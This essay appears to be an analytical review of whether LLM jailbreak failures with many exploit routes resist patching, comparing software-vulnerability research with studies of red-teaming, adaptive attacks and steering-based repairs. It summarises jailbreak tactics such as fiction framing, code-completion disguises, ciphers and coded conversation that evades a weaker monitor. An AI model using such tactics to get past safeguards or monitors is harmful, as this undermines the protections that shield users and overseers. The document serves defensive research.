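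Ozment and Schechter replied in 2006 with *Milk or Wine*, which used better data on a single operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They traced by hand when each of 140 vulnerabilities had entered the code and found that 87 were already present in the first version they studied. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the 7.5-year study to 28 in the second, and the downward trend was statistically significant by the end of the sixth year. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models. The only one that fitted acceptably implied that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws.

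Geer thinks the OpenBSD record probably counts as a case of removal. Putting 58 and 28 into the formula gives about 112 original flaws, of which people had found roughly three-quarters. This assumes equal effort in both halves, and neither Ozment and Schechter nor Rescorla could measure effort. Ozment and Schechter also counted closely related reports as one flaw, and warn that bundling some fixes may make depletion look faster than it was.

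The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both are compatible with a slow decline, and the one with more careful dates found it. But it took at least 2.6 years for people to report half of the original OpenBSD flaws that came to light during the study, and later versions added another 53. Developers often replace or retrain a language model much sooner than that, so even if its exploit routes were running out at the same pace, they probably wouldn't run out before then.

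Patching can still be worthwhile when it depletes the pool of flaws slowly. Rescorla reasons that if the pool is large, an attacker is unlikely to come across the same flaw a defender has just found. A reader's comment under Schneier's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015) points out that this depends on where each side looks. Patching helps if attackers and defenders find the same flaws, even when flaws are dense, but it may not help if they find different ones, even when flaws are sparse. Attackers and testers of language models use many of the same published methods, so patching known jailbreaks may well prevent more misuse than the number of remaining routes would suggest.

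### Spring's argument that there are always more

Spring argues from the theory of computation that the supply of vulnerabilities is effectively unlimited. On his account, a vulnerability is a set of program states that violates a security policy. Listing all vulnerabilities would require knowing which states a program can reach, and therefore whether it ever stops running. Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program.

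Spring argues that a theorem about idealised machines is still relevant to real computers, even though their memory is finite, because a program connected to a network can keep receiving input indefinitely. Even an isolated program using 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10 to the power of 8.4 billion possible states. If a proof could summarise every kilobyte in a single statement, there would still be about 10 to the power of a million combinations, far more than the 10⁷⁷ possibilities that cryptographers already consider hopeless to search.

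This is a good argument that nobody can be sure of having found every flaw in a large program, but it does not establish that there is always another flaw. A program can have an astronomical number of states and only a few mistakes, which are hard to find because there are so many states to search. Spring himself accepts that software tools can rule out particular kinds of flaw, and that writing interfaces in a more restricted language would remove a class of them.

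Spring also rejects the use of capture-recapture methods on fuzzing results. He argues that it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and that the searches are not independent. Böhme had more success partly because software can automatically identify some of the things he counts, such as the path an input takes through a program. Jailbreaks are more like Spring's crashes, because people have to decide which ones count as the same.

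Spring leaves open whether defenders can make the next vulnerability take more effort to find than it is worth. This matters more for resistance to patching than whether the number of vulnerabilities is infinite, because a model with endless routes could still be quite safe if each one took a skilled attacker a year to discover.

### What carries over to language models

Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, compare the search for jailbreaks to the search for zero-day exploits, attacks that defenders have never seen. They argue that developers patch the particular attack and that many similar ones may remain. New attacks are also much easier to produce than new defences, since bloggers can maintain lists of working jailbreaks and language models can generate more. The researchers report that one simple phrase for overriding earlier instructions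 worked on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. They expect attackers to keep winning until developers find more principled defences.

Their best historical example fits poorly with the claim that more routes mean more resistance. Errors in how programs handle memory make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year, and decades of securing languages such as C and fixing flaws one at a time have not got rid of them. Yet programmers can remove the common cause, as they can with SQL injection, by using a language such as Rust, which checks for these errors before the program runs and prevents nearly all of them.

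Flaws can also become sparse if someone is willing to pay. Williams-King and colleagues cite 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines in ordinary professional code. NASA spends about $30 million a year to keep one 400,000-line program at 0.01 per thousand, or about four bugs in total. Ordinary code of that length would have 6,000 to 20,000.

The comparison with software fails because removing a flaw means something different in a language model. A software vulnerability is in particular lines of code, and a correct fix permanently removes it from that version (although developers sometimes accept fixes that attackers then bypass). Retraining a language model changes weights that the model also uses for many other purposes. It may only reduce a jailbreak's success rate, say from 60% to 3%, while weakening several related jailbreaks and making an unrelated one work better. Rescorla's model can't represent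 these effects because it assumes that flaws leave the pool one at a time and that patches never add new ones.

Researchers can also follow a software flaw for years. In Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD, at least 61% of the lines in the last version they examined were unchanged from the first. A new language model trained from scratch need not keep any of the old weights, so there may be no sensible way to say which of its exploit routes were already in the earlier model.

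### Attackers that stop exploring

Researchers increasingly use one language model to attack another, and train the attacker with reinforcement learning. This training makes the attacker more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, so it finds working attacks efficiently but is a poor way to count how many kinds there are.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker rewarded only for success. After every two attacker updates, Tava trained the defending model to refuse some of the successful attacks. To measure variety, Tava converted attacks into vectors that roughly represent their meaning and calculated the average distance between attacks on the same request.

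After 24 updates, the attacks in three separate runs were 37% to 39% less varied than at the start. Meanwhile, the first attempt succeeded on 58% to 85% of 26 test requests, up from at most 4%. Some of the drop in variety occurred because the attacks grew longer, and longer attacks tend to have more similar vectors. Among attacks of similar length, the drop was about 30%.

The attackers also came to rely more on hypothetical framing, in which the attacker presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment. This tactic rose from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% late in training. The three runs used the same training method and the same two starting models but ended with different mixtures of tactics, so a tester counting common tactics would have got different answers from different runs. At the last update, hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of successes in one run,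 while in another it accounted for 32% and a different tactic for 30%.

Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), tested whether the attacker lost variety because the defender had learned to block its other attacks. When an attacker was trained against a defender that never changed, its variety still fell by 48% over 24 updates, so the defender's training cannot explain that decline. Variety fell by 45% for an attacker whose defender kept learning, but the small gap means little because there was only one run of each and the two had begun to differ before the first defender update. Tava's evidence points to the reward, which favours whatever already succeeds and gives the attacker nothing for trying something new.

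Late in the run with the unchanged defender, between 80% and 92% of attacks began with the same four words. The attacker had mostly stopped using other openings, although attacks with them still succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 60% for the common opening.

This can make routes appear to run out when the routes themselves haven't changed. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example, whose 200 successful attacks were of 40 kinds, then narrows its approach, so that its next 200 successes fall into only 12 kinds, with two seen once and two seen twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be new falls from 8% to 1%, and the Chao1 estimate of the number of unseen kinds falls from 16 to one. A developer who had been patching in the meantime could easily credit the patches, even if they had closed no routes.

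AFL's bias is less of a problem because it favours inputs that reach new parts of a program. Other researchers have rewarded attack-generating models for novelty as well as success, which should make the attacks more useful for estimating how many routes remain, though they would still not be a random sample.

### A hundred wordings, or one wording a hundred times

How a tester uses a fixed number of attempts can matter as much as how the attacker was trained. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of best-of-N attacks, which repeat a request up to N times until one attempt succeeds. The usual version searches broadly, making different small changes to the surface of the text each time. The other uses a deeper disguise that recasts the request as a code-completion task. It repeats the same disguised text on every attempt, so only the randomness in the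 model's output can change the result.

They tried both attacks with 100 harmful requests on three small open models protected by SAGE, a defence that instructs a model to assess a request before answering it. The table shows the share of requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Model | 100 surface variants | Code disguise, one attempt | Code disguise, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 4.7% | 67% |
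| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 1.8% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 0.2% | 15% |

If only answers with specific, usable help are counted, the last column falls to 24%, 8% and 1%, but the difference on Llama is still large. A tester who tried the code disguise once per request would probably not have counted it as a route, while one who tried it a hundred times would have called it the most serious weakness found.

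A hundred variants did far worse than a single text against SAGE, so the number of wordings was not what mattered there. Varying the text helped much more when Zhang and colleagues replaced SAGE with a separate classifier that screens requests. On Llama, with the same type of disguise, it raised the number of requests that got through from 13 to 57.

The likely reason is that SAGE has the model produce a new verdict with each answer, so an attacker who repeats the same text gets another chance at a favourable verdict. If a classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, the attacker has to change the text to get another chance. The number of available wordings could therefore predict fairly well how a classifier will hold up, but be nearly useless for predicting how a defence like SAGE will.

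Success rates for single attempts can also be misleading about which defence is stronger. In one comparison on Gemma, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and a standalone classifier stopped 95.6%. But after a hundred attempts per request, SAGE had failed on 12 of the 100 requests and the classifier on 10.

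## What counts as a patch, and how resistance to it is measured

How resistant a failure looks depends on the kind of patch developers apply, as SAGE and the standalone classifier show, and on what testers measure afterwards.

### Kinds of patch

A filter is a separate program that checks requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user, and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Developers can add or replace a filter without changing the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that an attacker may be able to get around this defense by conversing with the model in a code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

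Retraining changes the model's weights, usually through fine-tuning on examples of the attack paired with refusals. Developers can also edit the model's internals directly, either by permanently altering chosen weights or by adjusting the activations each time the model runs, for instance by adding a refusal direction.

Patches also differ in scope. Suppose someone gets a model to write malware by asking for it inside a story. Developers could block that exact story, which covers one prompt. They could train the model to refuse harmful requests inside any fiction, which covers one tactic. Or they could filter out malware however the user asks for it, which covers one behaviour. A broader patch closes more routes but is more likely to block harmless requests, such as those from security staff who study malware.

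In a FAR.AI comparison, Timm and colleagues ran their 500 expert-built attacks on Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. The number of universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to none, but the numbers for the other four subjects stayed about the same or rose. Grok 4.5 is a new model, so this may not be the effect of a deliberate patch. Whatever changed seems to have protected biology without blocking the tactics themselves, since many of the same attacks still worked in other subjects.

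These patches are of little use once a developer has released a model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute notes that anyone with the weights can switch off filters and cheaply remove the trained refusals, and that the developer can't patch copies it doesn't host. A failure in such a copy is therefore permanent, regardless of how many exploit routes it has.

### Four measurements

Testers need at least four measurements to tell how well a patch has worked. The first is whether the original attack, which developers used to make the patch, still succeeds. If it does, the patch has failed, but even if it doesn't, the patch may have blocked only one wording.

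Held-out variants are related attacks that the developers did not use when making the patch, and they show whether it generalises. Adaptive attacks are designed against the patched system, usually after many tries. Testers also need to measure harm to normal use, especially over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), because otherwise a filter that blocked everything would look perfect.

The claim that failures with more routes keep a higher attack success rate after a fix could refer to any of the three kinds of attack, and the results can differ greatly between them.

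*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from ordinary software involving plexus-utils, a library that Java build tools use. An archive, such as a zip file, gives each file inside it a name, and that name can include steps up to a higher folder. The library once followed these names without checking them, so a malicious archive could write files outside the folder the user chose. In 2016 the library's developers added a check that each file's full path began with the path of the chosen folder.

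Suppose the chosen folder is /home/ana/photos. An attack that tries to write to /home/ana/settings fails because that path doesn't start with /home/ana/photos. Variants that try to write higher up, in /home or above, fail for the same reason. But the check compares characters and ignores where a folder's name ends, so an attack can still write to /home/ana/photos_old.

| Measurement | Result of the 2016 patch |
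|---|---|
| Original attack | Blocked |
| Held-out variants that climb further up | Blocked |
| Adaptive attack, written with the check in mind | Succeeds |
| Normal use | Legitimate files still unpack |

More than nine years later, the developers closed the gap by requiring a separator after the folder's name. This second fix worked where the first had failed because its check put the boundary in the right place. The number of malicious file names can't explain the difference, since it was practically unlimited both before and after the second fix.

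### Patching from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tested how well patches generalise when developers have seen very few attacks. The researchers chose six published attack strategies, including ciphers, gradually escalating conversations, and prompts filled with many examples of a model complying. The defender saw as little as one successful attack from each strategy. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers used these to build five defences, most of which filtered the user's input.

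They tested each defence on new attacks of the same type and on variants it had not seen. For example, the cipher defence learned from requests written in a Caesar cipher or in numerical character codes, and was then tested on requests in Morse code, the unfamiliar variant. The target models were GPT-4o and two small open models, all now old.

The best defence was an existing filter that the researchers fine-tuned on the imitations. After one example per strategy, it cut the average attack success rate more than 240-fold on familiar attacks and more than 15-fold on unfamiliar variants. They set its threshold so that it refused harmless requests about as often as before. Another defence, which searched requests for suspicious patterns of text, also cut the rate more than 15-fold on familiar attacks after one example, but did much worse on unfamiliar ones.

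Training the best filter on the full set of imitations, rather than on the observed examples alone, cut the attack success rate across both test sets from about 12% to about 1.3%.

This is fairly strong evidence against counting routes by wording. Each strategy allows an enormous number of wordings, yet one example per strategy was enough for the best filter to block nearly all the new attacks. The evidence about counting by tactic is much weaker, because the filter was trained on an example of each of the six strategies and the researchers didn't test it on a seventh. They also chose the unfamiliar variants in advance, so no attacker could practise against the retrained filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew about the method might be able to design attacks around it.

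### What a repair does to nearby requests

A steady overall refusal rate, which Peng and colleagues maintained, may hide damage close to the repaired failure. *PatchBench* tests for this damage with 400 confirmed failures, 50 from each of eight open models. It evaluates four repair methods on four of the models. All four methods change activations while the model runs and leave the weights unchanged.

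For each failure, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants of the original prompt, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also wrote ten harmless prompts, five with the same structure as the original and five that reused its alarming words. A good repair makes the model refuse the original prompt and all 19 variants but still answer the ten harmless ones. The researchers also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that developers often use to check whether a change has damaged a model.

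The results for Gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, were as follows.

| Repair method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 98.8% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | −10.2 |
| AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | −4.0 |
| AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | −17.2 |
| CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | −0.5 |

AST adds a refusal direction to every prompt, while AdaSteer adjusts the strength of the change based on how harmful the prompt seems. The two methods stopped almost the same share of harmful prompts, but AST also made the model refuse more than two-thirds of the harmless ones.

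CAST, which steers only when the activations match a chosen pattern, barely affected the MMLU score, but the refusal rate on nearby harmless prompts rose by 22 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate rose by 26 points, while MMLU fell by less than a tenth of a point. On Gemma, AlphaSteer did little damage to nearby requests but caused a large drop in MMLU, so testers need to check both MMLU and refusals of nearby harmless prompts.

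The harmless prompts are deliberately difficult, so CAST would refuse far fewer than 22% of ordinary requests. The harmful variants are relatively easy because they reword the request without adding a new tactic. Before any repair, the four models refused between 18% and 40% of the harmful prompts, which suggests that many of these failures already depended on the exact wording.

A fair comparison between failures has to hold the harm to normal use constant. Otherwise, a developer could make a failure with many routes look easy to patch by using something like AST, which refuses nearly everything in the area. One way to prevent this is to tune every patch to cause the same amount of over-refusal before measuring how often attacks succeed.

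### Attacking a program after its repair

Researchers can test repairs to ordinary software more strictly than repairs to language models, because they can run an exploit and see whether it works. Iranmanesh and colleagues used one AI agent to attack a program and another to repair it, starting from 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. Once the repair blocked the first exploit, the attacking agent looked for another way to exploit the same vulnerability. The next repair had to block any exploit it found, and this continued for up to four rounds.

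In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a repair that had already blocked the original exploit. It found 68 bypasses in total. With other models playing both roles, between 31% and 47% of runs had at least one bypass, so the result doesn't depend much on the choice of model.

Iranmanesh and colleagues caution that 41% is an upper bound on the share of runs with a meaningfully different exploit. Their system rejected any attempt that repeated an earlier command and prompted the agent for something different, but didn't check whether the new exploit used another path or just disguised the old one. This caveat matters a great deal for a count by tactic, but less under the rule that two routes are distinct if closing one leaves the other open, because each bypass worked on a program that already blocked the original exploit.

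The agent's chance of finding another bypass did not fall in later rounds:

| Round | Runs that reached it | Runs with a new bypass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 41 (41%) |
| 2 | 41 | 15 (37%) |
| 3 | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| 4 | 8 | 4 (50%) |

Only runs with a bypass in one round went on to the next, so the later rounds contain the vulnerabilities that were hardest to repair. The bypass rate in those rounds could stay high even if each repair closed several routes. The last two rounds also include too few runs to show a trend.

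The repeated attacks improved the final repairs. The researchers tested the repairs with separately prepared attacks that the projects' official fixes block and that neither agent had seen. Averaged over the vulnerabilities, single-pass repairs stopped 78.1% of these attacks, and repairs made by the full method stopped 84.7%. On attacks that the official fixes had missed, the figure rose from 42.1% to 62.5%. Attacking the repaired program again accounted for more than half of the gain on the first set of attacks and about three-quarters on the second. The rest came from giving the repairing agent a working exploit at the start, but that part of the gain was not statistically significant on either set.

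These data could support a rough test of the claim in software. Iranmanesh and colleagues report how many bypasses the agent found for each vulnerability, so one could check whether vulnerabilities with more bypasses also had more held-out attacks that still worked after a single-pass repair. Because the bypasses and the held-out attacks come from different sources, this would avoid most of the circularity of using the same attacks to count routes and measure resistance.

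Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, found a lower rate of bypasses in a related experiment on five programs. After a defending agent stopped the original exploit, at least one other exploit worked in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18%. Some of these intervals fell while the defender was still working, and many came from the same sessions, so they are not 524 independent trials.

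In the same study, the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the program's code. But the attacker also won if the repair broke the program or failed to build, and the researchers examined only five of the rounds in detail. The result therefore shows that the agents seldom produced a complete, working repair, but not how often attackers found a way around a repair.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

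The most discouraging evidence about language models comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers proposing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing a fixed list of known attacks or running a general attack program not adapted to the defence.

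Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence. Their automated attacks repeatedly generate a prompt, score how close it comes to succeeding, and use the score to choose the next one. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand. The table shows how often the automated attacks succeeded.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
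|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 95% for one; every trial for the other |

One of the defences in the second row, MetaSecAlign, had an attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of prompt injections and 96% under adaptive attack. A developer who ran only the standard test would have thought the problem was almost solved. The 95% in the last row is the success rate for an attacker who knows how the defence works. Attackers without that knowledge still succeeded 76% of the time.

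On a selection of defences and scenarios that both the automated search and the human competitors had attacked, the search succeeded in 69% of cases and the competitors, taken together, succeeded in all of them. A defence that survives automated attacks may therefore still be weak.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing a defence on a small, fixed set of attacks can be misleading, and that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break. They see the same pattern in earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection and only training against attacks that kept adapting did better. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

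Their percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because they used different benchmarks for different defences and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break.

That choice makes sense for judging whether a defence is secure, but it would be a poor way to test the claim about routes. If a determined attacker succeeds more than 90% of the time against nearly everything, failures with three routes and with thirty will score close to 100%, and there will be almost no differences for the number of routes to predict. Differences are more likely to appear in how much work the attacker has to do.

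### The cost of an attack

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, which in its tests means an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. Finding a universal jailbreak took ten minutes for one system and more than seven hours for the other, roughly a 40-fold difference.

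The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so improvement in safeguards shows up in the hours needed to find one, not in whether one is found. If the testers had stopped after one hour, they would have reported one system as broken and the other as secure, but after eight hours they would have reported both as broken.

The 40-fold figure comes from only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the institute found that other subjects were often much easier to attack. The time an attack takes also depends on what attackers already know. The ten-minute attack used a publicly known vulnerability, while the seven-hour attack required a new jailbreak. If someone published that jailbreak and the developer didn't patch it, the next attacker might need only minutes.

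FAR.AI expresses the cost in dollars. Timm and colleagues estimated that an attacker with their tools, trying random combinations of known techniques, would have to spend about $58 to find one universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that finding one for either model by this method, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000.

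These are not market prices, and they apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They also leave out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, which cost more to run but can be particularly effective against well-defended models. The $14,000 figure therefore does not show how well either model would resist the kind of attacker Nasr and colleagues used.

Another drawback of using dollar costs of this kind to test the claim is that they depend on how many combinations work. With random search, the expected number of tries is one divided by the share of combinations that work. Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so finding one would take about 16 tries on average for Grok and about 56 for Gemini. FAR.AI's estimate also corrects for near-duplicate jailbreaks and accounts for the cost of each test, but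 it still depends heavily on the number of working combinations.

If researchers counted routes by wording and used this measure of resistance, they would find failures with more routes easier to exploit simply because they had measured nearly the same thing twice. Expert hours have less of this problem because experts don't choose attacks at random. But the hours are expensive to collect and vary with the expert, so a study of many failures would probably need several experts with the same time limit.

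### Flaws that nobody fixed

A jailbreak that keeps working for months may seem to resist patching when the developer has never tried to patch it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, is a likely example. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) gave it harmful requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. It refused every request when they asked directly, but a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked on all of them without any changes.

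Struppek and colleagues also developed two other attacks, in about 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time. At least three attacks therefore worked on the model, and a known flaw had persisted through a new release. This seems to support the claim that models with more exploit routes are more resistant to patching.

However, the researchers ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have added a filter. Even a crude filter that matched the published text would have stopped the unmodified jailbreak, so the jailbreak's complete success strongly suggests that DeepSeek had not tried to block it, although it may have tried and failed. Either way, the test doesn't show how well the flaw would have withstood a competent patch.

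Developers may also leave a jailbreak alone because they don't know about it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. How long a jailbreak survives can therefore depend on whether anyone reported it and whether the company thought it worth fixing. Williams-King and colleagues found a phrase still working on OpenAI's models after 22 months, but we would need to know what OpenAI had done to stop it before counting it as resistant.

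## The argument from many routes to resistance, premise by premise

Even when developers do try to fix a failure, people expect them to struggle if there are many ways to reach it. The reasoning has five premises:

1. The routes are distinct.
2. They are independent, so closing one leaves the rest open.
3. Each fix closes only one route.
4. Attackers can switch to another route cheaply.
5. New routes do not run out.

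Therefore, failures with more routes are more resistant to patching.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, even if every premise is true. If new routes never run out, a developer who closes them one at a time will never fully fix any failure. That would explain why patching fails in general, but not why it fails more often for a failure with thirty known routes than for one with three. The argument also needs something like the assumption that failures with more known routes yield new ones faster.

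### Routes as a graph

Exploit routes can be modelled as a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. The attacker is at one end and the failure is at the other. Each point in between is a step that some attack needs, such as the model failing to recognise a request as harmful. A route is a path from the attacker to the failure, and a fix blocks a point and every path through it.

A minimum cut is the smallest set of points a defender must close to cut off the attacker. Karl Menger proved in 1927 that its size equals the greatest number of routes that share no intermediate point, assuming no line runs straight from the attacker to the failure. If four routes share no intermediate point, closing a point can block only one of them, so the defender must close at least four. Less obviously, four closures are always enough if no larger set of separate routes exists.

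Suppose every attack combines one of five languages, one of six stories and one of four output formats, and that all the combinations work. There are 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 routes, but any five of them must include two with the same format. A developer could close all 120 by closing the four formats, so the minimum cut is four. Adding a hundred languages would raise the number of routes to 2,520 but leave the minimum cut at four. The number of fixes needed therefore depends on the minimum cut rather than the number of routes.

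Security researchers have long drawn graphs like this for computer networks. Jha, Sheyner and Wing describe an example in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* in which eight kinds of attack step produce a graph with 5,948 points and 68,364 lines. Removing all eight kinds would make the network safe, but removing fewer might be enough.

Their work also shows a limit of Menger's theorem, which assumes that a defender closes points one by one. A real fix, such as upgrading a vulnerable program, can remove lines all over the graph. Finding the smallest set of fixes is then NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large graph. Jha and colleagues suggest an approximation that repeatedly removes whichever attack step appears in the most remaining combinations. A developer could take a similar approach to jailbreaks by first fixing whatever the most working attacks have in common.

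The minimum cut is also the best place to monitor. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) proves this for a game in which a defender spot-checks points that an attacker might pass through. On any single path, the best point to check is the one nearest the target. For a language model, that point is the answer, which is one reason to filter answers as well as requests.

### Three cases

Suppose each fix has a 90% chance of working. The table shows how likely a developer is to close a failure completely in three cases.

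| Case | Number of routes | Chance of closing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Independent routes, with a fix for each | 12 | 0.9¹² ≈ 28% |
| Routes through one bottleneck, with a fix there | 12 | 90% |
| One route with endless variants | 1 | Close to zero |

The first two failures have the same number of routes, but the developer is about three times as likely to close the one with the bottleneck. The failure with a single route is the hardest to close. For that failure, the 90% is the chance that the fix stops any one variant, independently of the others. The fix has about a 10% chance of stopping 22 variants in a row and about a 1% chance of stopping 44, so a persistent attacker will almost certainly get through. Prompt injection may be a real example of such a route.

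Most failures probably fall somewhere between complete independence and a single bottleneck. Suppose twelve routes belong to three families, and each fix has a 90% chance of closing a whole family and otherwise closes none of it. The chance of closing everything is then 0.9³, or 73%. Three independent routes would give the same result, so the number of families matters rather than the number of routes.

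Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, do similar arithmetic for defences. If ten safety techniques each have a 10% chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is still 10%. Shared weaknesses make it easier for an attacker to get past a whole stack of safeguards, but they also help a developer who is closing exploit routes, because a single fix may be enough.

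### Are the routes distinct?

The argument requires only that failures can be ranked by their number of routes. A critic could say that this premise has no definite meaning, since the same prompts can count as ten routes or as one. But the exact numbers don't matter much if one failure has more routes than another however testers count them.

To keep this premise separate from the next, testers have to count routes without closing them, for instance by counting distinct tactics, and then run experiments to find out whether the routes are independent.

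### Does closing one leave the rest open?

Jailbreaks that look very different may have the same effect inside a model. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) report that six different attacks all weakened the same refusal direction. If a fix could protect that direction, the number of attacks would hardly affect how hard the model is to patch.

Someone who favours counting can reply that extra routes help the attacker even when they overlap. Wang, Singhal and Jajodia, in *Measuring the Overall Security of Network Configurations Using Attack Graphs*, accept that the number of vulnerabilities alone does not determine how secure a network is, but argue that several paths together are less secure than any one of them alone. They give each step a score for difficulty and treat the scores like electrical resistances. The scores of successive steps add up,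 while two alternative paths with resistances r₁ and r₂ have a combined resistance r given by

1/r = 1/r₁ + 1/r₂.

In their example, an intruder can take full control of a machine by three paths, with resistances of 13, 16 and 23. The whole network's resistance is about 11.9, lower than that of the easiest path.

The difference is small because all three paths end with the same step, which has a resistance of 10. If the paths shared no steps, the formula would give about 5.5. With the shared step, the total cannot fall below 10, however many routes lead to that step. Extra routes make a failure easier to reach, but a bottleneck limits how much easier.

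Coalson and Hong's main experiment shows that a count can be a poor measure of independence, this time with the attacker trying to disable the model's ways of refusing. They retrained Llama3-8B over ten rounds, each time finding a direction that the model relied on to refuse. In one version of the training, the model had to learn to refuse with all the directions found so far removed. In the other, only the latest direction was removed. Both versions produced ten directions. Removing all ten raised the attack success rate to 1% in the first model and 97% in the second.

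### Does each fix close only one route?

Independent routes can still have a common fix, such as a filter on answers that blocks malware however the user asked for it.

Developers of ordinary software often fix only the route they were shown. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for previously unknown flaws, describes Windows and Chromium patches that blocked the path used by a demonstration exploit but left the root cause in place. Attackers then triggered the original flaw by a different path. An iOS patch checked a size against an upper limit but not a lower one.

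But some fixes for language models are much broader. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reports that one small trained addition to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model cut the success rate of each of three attacks from 100% to 0%. Two of the attacks work through the meaning of the prompt, and the third searches for effective strings of tokens. This result covers only one model and three published attacks, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that each route needs its own fix.

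*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that suppress refusal in models that reason before answering. Disabling 3% of them, an apparently small change, brought the probability of harmful output below 10%. The researchers kept the number low when generating text because disabling many heads can make a model's output collapse.

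A fix at a bottleneck may therefore damage normal use, since harmless requests can depend on the same point. In the *PatchBench* tests on a small Qwen model, applying a refusal direction to every prompt stopped the model from answering 3.1 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than a more selective method did, but also 27.4 points more of the nearby harmless prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the selective method tended to make the model refuse harmless prompts with the same structure as a harmful one, even when they contained none of its alarming words.

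The effect on answers to harmless requests varies a great deal between methods and models. Coalson and Hong's training reduced the average success rate of six attacks on Llama3-8B from 10.9% to 0.5%. The share of 50 harmless but alarming requests that the model answered fell from 98% to 92%, a difference of three requests. A rival method reduced attack success to 2.0%, but the model then answered only 60% of those requests. On the older Llama2-7B, Coalson and Hong's method reduced the share answered from 72% to 46%.

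Narrow fixes also harm normal use, which may be the best support for the claim that the number of routes predicts resistance. Suppose each fix makes a model refuse 1% of the harmless requests it would otherwise have answered. Three fixes would make it refuse about 3% of harmless requests, and thirty would make it refuse 26%. A developer who could tolerate refusing 5% would have to stop after five fixes, which would be enough for a failure with three routes but would leave 25 open for a failure with thirty. Since a fair comparison holds the harm to normal use constant, the failure with more routes would be more resistant even if every fix worked perfectly.

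Nobody seems to know how quickly such losses add up in practice. *PatchBench* repaired failures separately, and recommends that future work check for interference between repairs and for a build-up of wrongly refused requests. If the fixes overlap, the total loss from thirty of them may be much less than 26%.

### Can attackers switch cheaply?

Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, reports that about half of the zero-day exploits observed in the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that developers had already patched. He explains that attackers choose the easiest option, and that reviving a known flaw remains worthwhile as long as developers don't consistently fix root causes. The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities* gives the share for the whole year, when researchers found 41 zero-days.

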